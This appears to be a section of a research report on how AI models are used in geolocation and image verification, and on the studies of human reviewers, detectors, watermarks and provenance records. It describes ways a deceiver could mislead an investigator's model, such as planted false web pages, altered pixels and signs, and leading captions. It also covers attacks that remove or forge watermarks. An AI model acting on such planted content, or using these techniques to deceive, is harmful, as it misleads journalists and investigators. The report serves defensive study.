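None of these accounts shows that anyone deliberately targeted an investigator's AI tool. The invented fitness tracker was a deliberate test of ordinary chatbots, and the Pravda network is likewise suspected of trying to influence chatbots in general. An attack on the tools of a newsroom or police force might already have happened without anyone recognising it.

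A successful attack looks like an ordinary error. During protests in Los Angeles, Grok identified photos of National Guard troops asleep on a floor as pictures from the 2021 evacuation of Afghanistan, according to WITNESS's Reuters Institute article. The photos were genuine, and a newspaper had published them. Grok's answer would have looked the same if someone had altered the photos' pixels to cause it.

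It is also hard to tell whether a deceiver meant to fool software or people. The Evin clip was grainy and black-and-white, which hindered both reverse image search and GetReal's models, but also made it look like security footage to human viewers.

Evidence of an attack may also be lost. To reconstruct one, an investigator would need the original file, the exact question put to the model, the model's version and every web page it retrieved. Social media platforms recompress files, AI companies withdraw old models, and a deceiver can delete a false page after it has misled the investigator. Police forces and armies also have little reason to publish their mistakes.

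The best proof would be a file whose altered pixels reliably make the tool give a different answer than it gives for a clean copy, together with messages that show whom the attacker meant to deceive. An investigator who kept no logs probably couldn't show even that the altered pixels changed the answer.

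## Studies of analysts and fact-checkers

The usual safeguard against an unreliable model is to have a person check its work. Expert reviewers might catch deception, or they might mostly approve whatever fluent answer the model gives. Researchers have studied this mainly with crowdworkers and written claims, and rarely with professionals. In one of the experiments below, people accepted wrong AI answers about a third of the time, and in another, about two-thirds of the time.

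### Professionals and fabricated threat reports

*Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) tested whether cybersecurity professionals could tell genuine threat reports from fakes written by a language model. Threat reports describe attackers, their methods and the software flaws they exploit. Analysts collect many of them from public websites, which makes this work a form of OSINT, though it involves no pictures.

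The researchers used the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They trained it further on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 entries from a public database of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. Then they gave it the first sentence of a genuine text and had it write the rest. After a sentence that called APT41 a state-sponsored espionage group, the model wrote that the group, which is Chinese, was Russian and based in Moscow.

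Ten professionals, with 15 years of experience on average, each judged 28 genuine and 28 generated texts. Nobody saw both a generated text and the genuine one it was based on.

| | Labelled true | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts | 206 (74%) | 74 (26%) |
| Generated texts | 220 (79%) | 60 (21%) |

They accepted the fakes slightly more often than the real reports. In total they got 266 of 560 judgements right, or 47.5%, which is about what they would have scored by tossing a coin. (The paper also gives the accuracy as 36.8%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

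The study is weaker evidence about participants' daily work than it seems, because they couldn't use search engines. Anyone with a search engine can find out in seconds which country APT41 comes from. Some of the false details, such as the wrong version number for a WordPress plugin, were also nearly impossible to catch from memory.

The fakes that the professionals rejected tended to contain more language errors. Unlike GPT-2, current models make few such errors, so this clue is mostly gone. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (2025) lists a 2023 paper by Song and colleagues on generating fake threat reports with another model, GPT-Neo. A replication would be more informative about present risks if it used a current model and let the professionals look things up.

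Ranade and colleagues also fed generated text to a program that turns threat reports into a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The program extracted "clicks an icon" and "connect the service" from one clumsy fake sentence about the SolarWinds hack and recorded them as the attackers' methods. A query for those methods returned these two and two genuine ones. The result left out the odd wording that might have made an analyst suspicious. The researchers showed this with a single example and didn't test whether analysts would notice the fake methods.

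### Wrong answers with good explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested what happens when an AI model explains its verdict. They split 80 crowdworkers into five groups and gave each person 20 claims to judge, half of them true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to be hard to check. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged correctly, depending on whether ChatGPT was right about the claim:

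| Help given | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed a difference. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

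The overall averages hide this. With explanations, people were right 74% of the time, and with passages 73%, but the explanations took one minute per claim and the passages two and a half. Explanations therefore look like the better tool, as long as the model is usually right. If p is the share of claims that the model gets right, and the figures in the table stay the same, then

accuracy with explanations = 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

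accuracy with passages = 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

Explanations and passages do equally well when p is about 0.70, and explanations do worse below that. ChatGPT's p was 0.78, not far above this threshold. These numbers are rough because each group had only 16 people. But a deceiver can choose a picture that the model already gets wrong, in which case p is zero and only the right-hand column of the table applies.

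Showing people the passages together with a wrong explanation helped little, if at all. Their accuracy was 43%, and the difference from their accuracy with the explanation alone could have been due to chance. The two-sided arguments reduced the damage from wrong verdicts but also removed much of the benefit of right ones.

People who saw through a wrong explanation often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then gave those same facts. Better models probably contradict themselves less often, which would give reviewers fewer such clues.

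Newer models can argue well for false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The models shifted average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who talked to the model arguing for the theory rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI. More encouragingly, debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments.

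### Giving people the evidence

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found much less blind acceptance. They gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims each. Each claim came with a verdict from a small open model and two source documents, one click away. Half of the verdicts were wrong. The crowdworkers had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

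Most participants (64%) opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that gave participants links to outside websites, they clicked the links only 10% to 28% of the time.

Adding a written explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, even when it set out why the model was uncertain. But it did make people less likely to open all the documents (55% to 57% did, compared with 83% without an explanation). Some people also took statistics in a document as a sign of a respectable source, although the documents didn't name their sources. A deceiver could easily exploit this by adding numbers to a false page.

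The evidence may not be the main reason these people did better than those in Si and colleagues' experiment. A model that is wrong half the time makes people suspicious. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any, whereas in a newsroom that choice takes time. Everyone in this experiment could open the documents, so it doesn't show how people would have done without them.

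*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), examined an AI assistant's evidence separately from its verdict. Crowdworkers checked factual sentences written by Gemini, with help from the assistant, which searched the web. The researchers ran ten versions of the experiment, with about 72 people in each, and looked most closely at the 280 sentences the assistant was least sure about.

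People who saw only the assistant's search results and selected quotations were right more often than unaided people when the assistant's hidden verdict was right (79% against 71%), and no less often when it was wrong (64% against 62%). People who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but significantly less often than unaided people when it was wrong. The interface had warned them in several places that the assistant could be mistaken.

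So it seems better to show a reviewer the evidence the model found than its conclusion, assuming the evidence is trustworthy. Si and colleagues took their passages from Wikipedia, and Warren and colleagues told people to consider the documents reasonably reliable, so neither experiment can show what happens when a deceiver has written the evidence. In Shah and Ozgur's test, the false article that badly misled GPT-5 had little effect on a small group of people. That is a good sign for human review, but those people did not see AI output supporting the false article.

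### Does experience help?

Jain and colleagues later repeated their experiment with people from the same pool, who had become more practised. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The search results and quotations no longer improved their judgements on the difficult sentences, and the full output, with verdict and confidence score, now made them less accurate than unaided people.

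In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an algorithm or a person. Those who knew least about AI slightly distrusted the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If the same holds for geolocation, a colleague who has just learned to use AI models may be a worse reviewer than one who has never used them.

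In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public with similar age and education.

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training probably helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets had volunteered for the study. They also took the test in May 2025, about two years after Horowitz and Kahn published the results for the general public, and most people had had more time by then to see chatbots make mistakes. Cadets are also students rather than working analysts.

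Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. As geolocation models improve, investigators will have fewer chances to learn that checking catches errors. The remaining errors will include those that deceivers deliberately caused.

### Journalists and investigators

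In the study that most closely resembled newsroom work, 24 US journalists role-played breaking news stories and had to decide whether videos were authentic. They could use DeFake, a deepfake detection tool. According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024), they usually began with traditional methods, such as calling established sources, and turned to the tool when they hit an obstacle, such as a lack of time. They checked more thoroughly when a video could have a large political or social impact.

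A few participants relied too much on the tool, especially when its result matched their first impression. This could matter for geolocation, because a false caption can both create that impression and influence the model's answer. A journalist who sees a photo of Kyiv captioned "Los Angeles" and mentions the Los Angeles fires when asking a chatbot about it may mistake the chatbot's agreement for independent confirmation.

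The same line of research has included intelligence analysts. The University of Zurich describes studies with 30 of them in the United States, which explored what analysts need from a deepfake detector but not how often a detector misleads them.

Practitioners have commented on geolocation itself. Bellingcat's Foeke Postma told Columbia Journalism Review that chatbots help him interpret details he might not notice at once, such as vegetation or building styles. The researcher Mike Caulfield called a chatbot's reasoning "just a first draft", valuable for the clues that someone can verify. He warned that people without expertise can't tell good reasoning from invention. For example, anyone who knows that screenshots don't carry a camera's metadata could have quickly dismissed Copilot's invented forensic report.

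These are opinions, though well-informed ones. The geolocation tests described earlier scored models alone or compared them with people, but didn't measure whether an investigator using a model does better than either one alone.

Palmieri and colleagues found that research on AI for OSINT rarely includes evaluation by human analysts. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the daily work of threat analysts at a large technology company. The models often struggled to distinguish correct information from incorrect, so the researchers' system relies on human experts and outside databases to correct them. The test measured the models' errors but not what share of those errors the experts catch.

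None of the experiments described here gave working OSINT analysts both manipulated images and a current model's answers. Arguments for or against human review in geolocation therefore still rely on analogy with other tasks or conditions.

### When a reviewer is likely to catch the error

Jain and colleagues' results include the best evidence that human review can work. Their assistant alone was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when they replaced its verdicts on the 280 least certain sentences with the majority vote of people who had seen its evidence. This worked because the assistant's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, which may not be true when the assistant is deceived. In Shah and Ozgur's test, GPT-5's confidence stayed high while most of its answers were wrong, and reviewing only the least certain answers would miss confident errors like these.

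A reviewer also has to check something that the deceiver didn't prepare for. Suppose a model places a street in Paris because of an altered sign that reads "Rue de Rivoli". A reviewer who checks the photo will find that the sign does say that. If the model relied on a false web page, opening the link will also confirm the claim. Comparing the junction with a satellite image or finding a second video would be a better test. Investigators who follow the usual steps of geolocation already do this, so a careful investigator with an afternoon to spare is probably a real obstacle to deception.

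An editor who has only five minutes and a persuasive paragraph to go on is in much the same position as the crowdworkers in Si and colleagues' study. Even an expert can't catch an error in a picture that a model filtered out before anyone saw it.

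## Safeguards and how far they have been tested

A reviewer who doubts a picture can examine the file as well as the scene it shows. Detectors look for traces of AI generation, watermark readers look for a hidden signal that some generators add, and provenance data records what produced the file. Because these methods only address authenticity, they cannot expose a genuine photo with a false caption. Investigators need other checks for place and date.

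### Detectors and the pictures people actually share

Detectors do much worse on fakes that have circulated online than on the collections researchers usually test them with. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, gathered 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images from news reports, fact-checks and social media posts, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested ten conventional programs that score an image, six vision-language models trained for forensic work, and eight general-purpose models:

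| | AI images caught | Real photos called AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors, average | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| Forensic models, average | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| General-purpose models, average | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| *Gemini 3.8 Flash* | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| *Kimi K3* | 57.3% | 3.1% |
| *GPT-5.6 Sol* | 40.5% | 1.7% |
| *PE-518 (conventional)* | 22.8% | 1.7% |

The researchers built PE-518 themselves. It averaged 95% on eight older benchmarks, counting fakes and real photos equally, but only 61% on this one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught 87% of the AI portraits in Kim and colleagues' test, caught fewer than half of these images. (Yu and colleagues switched off or limited the general-purpose models' reasoning, so these models might do better in normal use.)

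Some older benchmarks are also easier than they look. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) found that every real image in Chameleon, a collection meant to represent pictures from the web, is exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A program could therefore label almost every image correctly by checking only its width.

Pandey's own experiments show that the traces left by image generators can be fragile. Many generators first produce a compressed version of a picture, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Compressing and decoding such an image again barely changes it, but changes a photograph more. With the generator's exact decoder, a test based on this difference detected 94% to 100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of real photos by mistake. With a nearly identical decoder, it detected only 7% to 42%. Investigators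 seldom know which generator made a picture, let alone which version.

Pandey also trained detectors to recognise the trace. Their scores fell by 19 to 27 percentage points when a picture was resized once and saved again, as social media platforms routinely do, or when it was slightly blurred. Unless the training included blurred real photos, the detectors wrongly flagged 13% to 40% of degraded photographs, which is a serious problem for anyone checking shaky footage of a real attack.

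Small edits are even harder to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 of their edited images. For 17 of these pairs, most of the 24 detectors accepted both versions as real. In one, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a picture of a shopfront and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. For that pair, no detector accepted the original and rejected the edit.

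The general-purpose models also owe some of their lead to clues that a deceiver could remove. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 posts down to the picture itself, the share of fakes caught rose by 5 percentage points for the conventional detectors but fell by 13 points for the general-purpose models. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a train picture because of its Sora watermark, then accepted the cropped version as plausible news footage. Some models also relied on background knowledge of events, which won't help with something that happened an hour ago. Kimi K3, for example, flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire.

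Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work when a newsroom checks many pictures. DW receives about 140,000 agency pictures a day. If Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly flagged 1.6% of them, DW would have to clear about 2,200 genuine pictures daily. If 100 of the day's pictures were fake (an invented figure), Gemini would catch 60 and miss 40. About 97% of its warnings would be false, so discarding every flagged picture would mostly remove genuine ones.

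Judging images by eye isn't a reliable alternative. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people correctly identified images as real or AI-generated 54% of the time, although they spent only about seven seconds on each.

### Invisible watermarks

An image generator can watermark its pictures by slightly changing the pixels in a pattern that matching software recognises. Investigators can then check for the watermark instead of judging by a picture's appearance. Google's SynthID is the best documented of these systems.

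*SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper by the watermark's developers, describes a test on 10,000 images with 30 kinds of alteration, including crops, compression, filters and added text. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the watermarks when the alterations varied randomly in strength, and 99.72% when each was at its most severe. The best rival system found 90.6% and 83.4%, respectively.

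These figures are excellent, but the developers chose the alterations and trained the system to withstand such changes. Their table doesn't cover attempts to remove the mark or to forge one on a genuine picture. They discuss both threats and say their main goal is to make large-scale attacks too expensive without access to the system's internals. Attackers with that access are much harder to stop. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites research in which attacks to remove or forge AI fingerprints succeeded over 80% of the time when attackers had such access.

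Watermark detectors can also fail after ordinary handling of an image. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, reports that SynthID missed an AI image after someone photographed it on a screen. Investigators often receive footage that was recorded from a screen, as the Borhan Street video was. EBU Spotlight also reports that Reuters tested Meta's separate watermark in July 2026 and found that Meta's tool missed some of the company's own images after cropping. Meta replied that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

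An early copy gives the reader a better chance. In September 2026 an X account shared a picture of the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hugging the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Lead Stories found a watermark from Google's AI in the earliest versions, which dated from July. It also checked the story that came with them:

- The early versions showed a case number and a document number. Neither appeared in the nearly 3.5 million pages on Epstein that the US Justice Department had released.
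- A caption placed the scene at an event held by the investment firm BlackRock in New York in June 2014. Merz joined the firm in January 2016.

Those two findings would have made the picture very doubtful even without the watermark.

Finding a watermark doesn't establish whether the event in a photo happened, either. The sharpened photo of the US pilot in Kuwait carried Google's watermark but showed a real event. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photo could presumably use an AI tool to make a trivial change to it, then cite the watermark as evidence that it was fake.

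### Signed provenance records

Under C2PA, a technical standard named after the industry coalition behind it, a camera or program attaches a digitally signed record, often called Content Credentials, to the file, showing what made or edited it. If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, shows a result that lists the issuer, the model, the time of generation and whether the signature is trusted.

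This record is more informative than a "watermark found" result, but it is metadata, so it is easily lost. Washington Post reporters uploaded a marked AI video to eight social media platforms, according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. All eight stripped the record, and only YouTube added a warning, which it hid in the description. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, found that just saving a video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere could remove the metadata.

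Platforms have become somewhat better at labelling AI-generated content. In an October 2025 audit, Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit, from March 2026, of more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the test posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Results also depended on the generator. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. These audits counted visible labels, so some of the unlabelled files might still have contained a mark.

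Rules that took effect in California and the EU on 2 August 2026 require companies to offer public detectors for content from their own generators. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports a test, run with WITNESS, of 13 large providers. The testers could find no dedicated public detector for seven of them. Of the other six, only one company's detector recognised all the images from its own generator.

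### Why a missing mark proves nothing

In May 2026, OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to its images, which already carried Content Credentials (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). A picture from ChatGPT can now carry both. But OpenAI's public checker can detect only signals from the company's own tools, and only if they remain in the file. OpenAI tells developers to treat a negative result as an absence of evidence, not as proof that a person made the picture.

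The picture might come from another company's generator or a model that predates the marks. Someone may have cropped the file, saved it without metadata or photographed it on a screen. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* adds that many makers of image generators have little incentive to adopt marks.

Some invented numbers show how little a negative result is worth. Suppose that half of all fakes come from generators that add a mark, and that 60% of those marks survive until an investigator checks the file. A check will then find a mark in 30% of fakes and miss it in the other 70%. If the investigator starts out thinking that a picture is equally likely to be real or fake, and real pictures never carry a mark, finding none lowers the chance of a fake only to

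0.7 / (0.7 + 1) = 41%

Even this assumes that deceivers choose their generators carelessly. If they always use one without marks, the chance stays at 50%.

Treating a photo as suspicious because it lacks Content Credentials is also a mistake. Platforms strip these records from genuine files too, and a witness's ordinary phone may never have created them.

### How Full Fact traced a video to Temboro

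A claim about where a video was filmed needs its own evidence. In September 2025, a video on X showed a crowd of women in niqabs walking past a brick wall. The caption said it was London, and the post got more than 1.7 million views, according to Full Fact's *Video shows Muslim women in Indonesia not London*. The background showed little except the end of the wall, some trees and a few blurry buildings.

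Full Fact's *From London to Java* (2025) describes how a reverse image search led to the same video on TikTok, with a location tag for Al Fatah Temboro, an Islamic boarding school on the Indonesian island of Java. The tag was still only one account's claim against another's, so the fact-checkers looked for more footage. They found a similar compilation on Facebook that showed a sign and clearer views of the buildings.

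Full Fact gave ChatGPT stills from the compilation, told it about the school and asked for coordinates. The coordinates led to a Street View match for one of the clips, outside the gates of the school's dormitories. But the video in question showed a different place, which neither ChatGPT nor the other models Full Fact tried could find because the clip had too few distinctive features.

The fact-checkers finished the geolocation by hand, which took hours. They worked out from better copies that the wall had an entrance set at an angle, that the street was fairly straight, and that a tiled building in the background had green lintels over its windows. They compared these details with satellite images and found a matching street on the east side of the campus, which they confirmed in Street View.

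Pixel Envy's *'How A.I. Helped Locate a Viral Video's True Origin' Was by Ignoring* objects that a map search for the school's name would have done everything ChatGPT did here. This seems right. The case is a good example of how to treat a model's answer, but poor evidence that the model saved time.

Full Fact asked ChatGPT a leading question that named the suspected school. This did no harm because the fact-checkers compared the coordinates with Street View and saw that the coordinates belonged to a different clip. If they had accepted ChatGPT's answer as a second source confirming the TikTok tag, they would have counted the tag twice.

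### When a second confirmation adds nothing

Investigators often gain confidence when several tools agree, but the gain depends on whether the tools rely on different evidence. The calculation uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a confirmation if the claim is true ÷ chance of a confirmation if it is false)

In an example with invented figures, a claim that a video shows a certain town starts with a 20% chance of being true. A tool is three times as likely to confirm the claim if it is true as if it is false.

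| Evidence | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| One tool confirms | 0.75 | 43% |
| A second, independent tool confirms | 2.25 | 69% |
| The second tool only reads the same planted sign | 0.75 | 43% |

If both tools read the same sign, the second tool's answer adds nothing, because it would have confirmed the claim anyway. If an investigator discovers that someone planted the sign, the chance that the claim is true falls from 43% back to 20%, because the first tool would have confirmed the claim whether or not it was true.

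The investigator could instead ignore both tools and match the junction and the roof lines to a satellite image. If such a match is 50 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it raises the chance that the claim is true from 20% to 93%.

In practice, detectors often miss the same fakes. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, all ten conventional programs missed the same image 94 times. Given how many fakes each one missed, this would have happened about 23 times if their errors were unrelated. For 222 of the 600 fakes, at least three quarters of all 24 detectors accepted the image as real.

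Combining different kinds of detector can help. Gemini caught 45 of the 94 images that every conventional program missed. But a newsroom that rejects a picture whenever either of two detectors flags it also gets the false alarms of both. Yu and colleagues tested this rule on 80 pairs, each made up of a conventional program and a general-purpose model, and only 35 pairs had better balanced accuracy than the general-purpose model alone.

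### Questions, records and second looks

EBU Spotlight's *The OSINT prompt for AI-powered image geolocation* recommends asking a model to list the visible clues first, reason from them to a place, discuss any that conflict, and state its confidence. Users may add outside information, such as the location of the account that posted the picture, but should tell the model to prioritize what is visible.

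In the guide's example, the EBU gave Gemini a screenshot from a live video of a protest. Gemini named the square in front of the Tel Aviv Museum of Art with high confidence, and Google Maps confirmed the location. But a building in the video had the words "Tel Aviv Museum of" on it, and the EBU had also typed those words into its question. The example therefore can't show how well the method works on a difficult picture or one with a false sign.

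The list of clues is still useful to a person, who can see at once if the model has overlooked a sign. The confidence rating is riskier because GPT-5 remained confident when a false article misled it, and a "high" rating could encourage automation bias in the person reading it.

Some common advice has experimental support, though often from other tasks, while some rests only on professional judgement:

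| Advice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Ask neutral questions | Small tests. A leading question changed Gemini's answer about the Kyiv photo, and loaded questions led chatbots to cite Russian state-tied sources more often. |
| Warn the model about false clues | Experiments on edited photos, with gains from none to moderate and some loss on genuine photos. |
| Treat the place as a lead and match it by hand | Tests showing that models often miss the exact spot, plus long professional practice. No trial has measured how many deceptions the matching catches. |
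| Test authenticity separately | Cases such as the Evin Prison video, in which a real place lent credibility to a suspected fake. |
| Look for evidence against the answer | Experiments with research agents, which did somewhat better when told to verify what they found. None involved locating pictures. |
| Keep the prompts and outputs | Professional judgement, supported by tests in which answers changed with the wording, the day or the model version. |

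The easiest way to find evidence against a proposed location is to ask what else the photo would have to show if it had been taken there. In the Noordwijk photo, the missing pier counted against Scheveningen however many other details fitted. This check can go wrong if the missing feature was out of frame or someone edited it out, so it helps to check several features from different parts of the scene.

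Besides the items needed to reconstruct an attack, a useful record contains the date, the full answer and the software's log of which tools ran. WITNESS asked Gemini to run a reverse video search on an AI-generated clip of OpenAI's Sam Altman shoplifting. According to the Reuters Institute article, Gemini found no match, but its answer contained irrelevant information instead of a statement that it couldn't help. Without a log, a colleague might mistake such an answer for the result of a real search.

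### What professional and official standards ask for

The Berkeley Protocol dates from 2020, before the public had chatbots like ChatGPT, but its rules extend easily to AI prompts. An investigator who has to log search terms and assumptions can log prompts in the same place. Under the protocol, investigators should also work with several possible explanations and not favour one.

The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, similarly requires analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. Under these standards, an analyst who used a model to place an image in Aleppo would have to treat the model's output as a source and explain why it should be believed. The standards describe what a sound judgement should contain, but they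 aren't evidence that analysts who follow them catch more fakes.

WITNESS wants people who know the local language, society and politics to lead investigations, since they are more likely to notice a detail that doesn't belong. It also asks investigators to learn how generative models behave and to disclose where they used AI. The strongest objection to relying on technical safeguards is in the same article. Well-funded newsrooms can get advanced detectors, while people who film abuses in poorer countries may have no way to contest a machine's verdict on their footage. For example, Nvidia is offering its new video detector to broadcasters, news agencies and content moderators, with only a demo for everyone else. (EBU Spotlight got mixed results from the demo.)

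Uploading the footage is also a risk in itself. WITNESS warns that AI companies may store or reuse the images and questions investigators send them. Palmieri and colleagues describe a related dispute over police work, in which some researchers argue for models that run on an agency's own computers. These keep the material private but may be weaker than the best commercial models.

### Dividing the work

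Palmieri and colleagues conclude that the most defensible arrangement for now is for models to help collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and decision support. They base this conclusion on how little research exists on AI verification. No study they reviewed compared this division of work with another when someone was attempting deception.

Bellingcat's practice is similar. Postma and Ramalho found in preliminary tests that the tools Bellingcat is building for AI agents improved the agents' geolocations, but they still think people are needed to find the exact spot. They point out that a wrong location can get people killed if a military uses it, and that Bellingcat's reputation depends on getting locations exactly right.

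The main objection to these safeguards is the time they take. Full Fact spent hours on one video, and no newsroom can do that for every picture it receives. A reasonable compromise is to spend that time on claims where a mistake would do the most harm, such as an accusation of murder or a location that someone might bomb, and to publish less certain claims as uncertain or not at all.

An organisation could catch sorting errors by having people check a random sample of the pictures that the model discards. If 1% of the discards are mistakes, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. This would reveal a general weakness with fairly little work, but it would be a poor defence against someone who altered one important photo, since a sample of 300 from 10,000 discarded pictures has only a 3% chance of including it.
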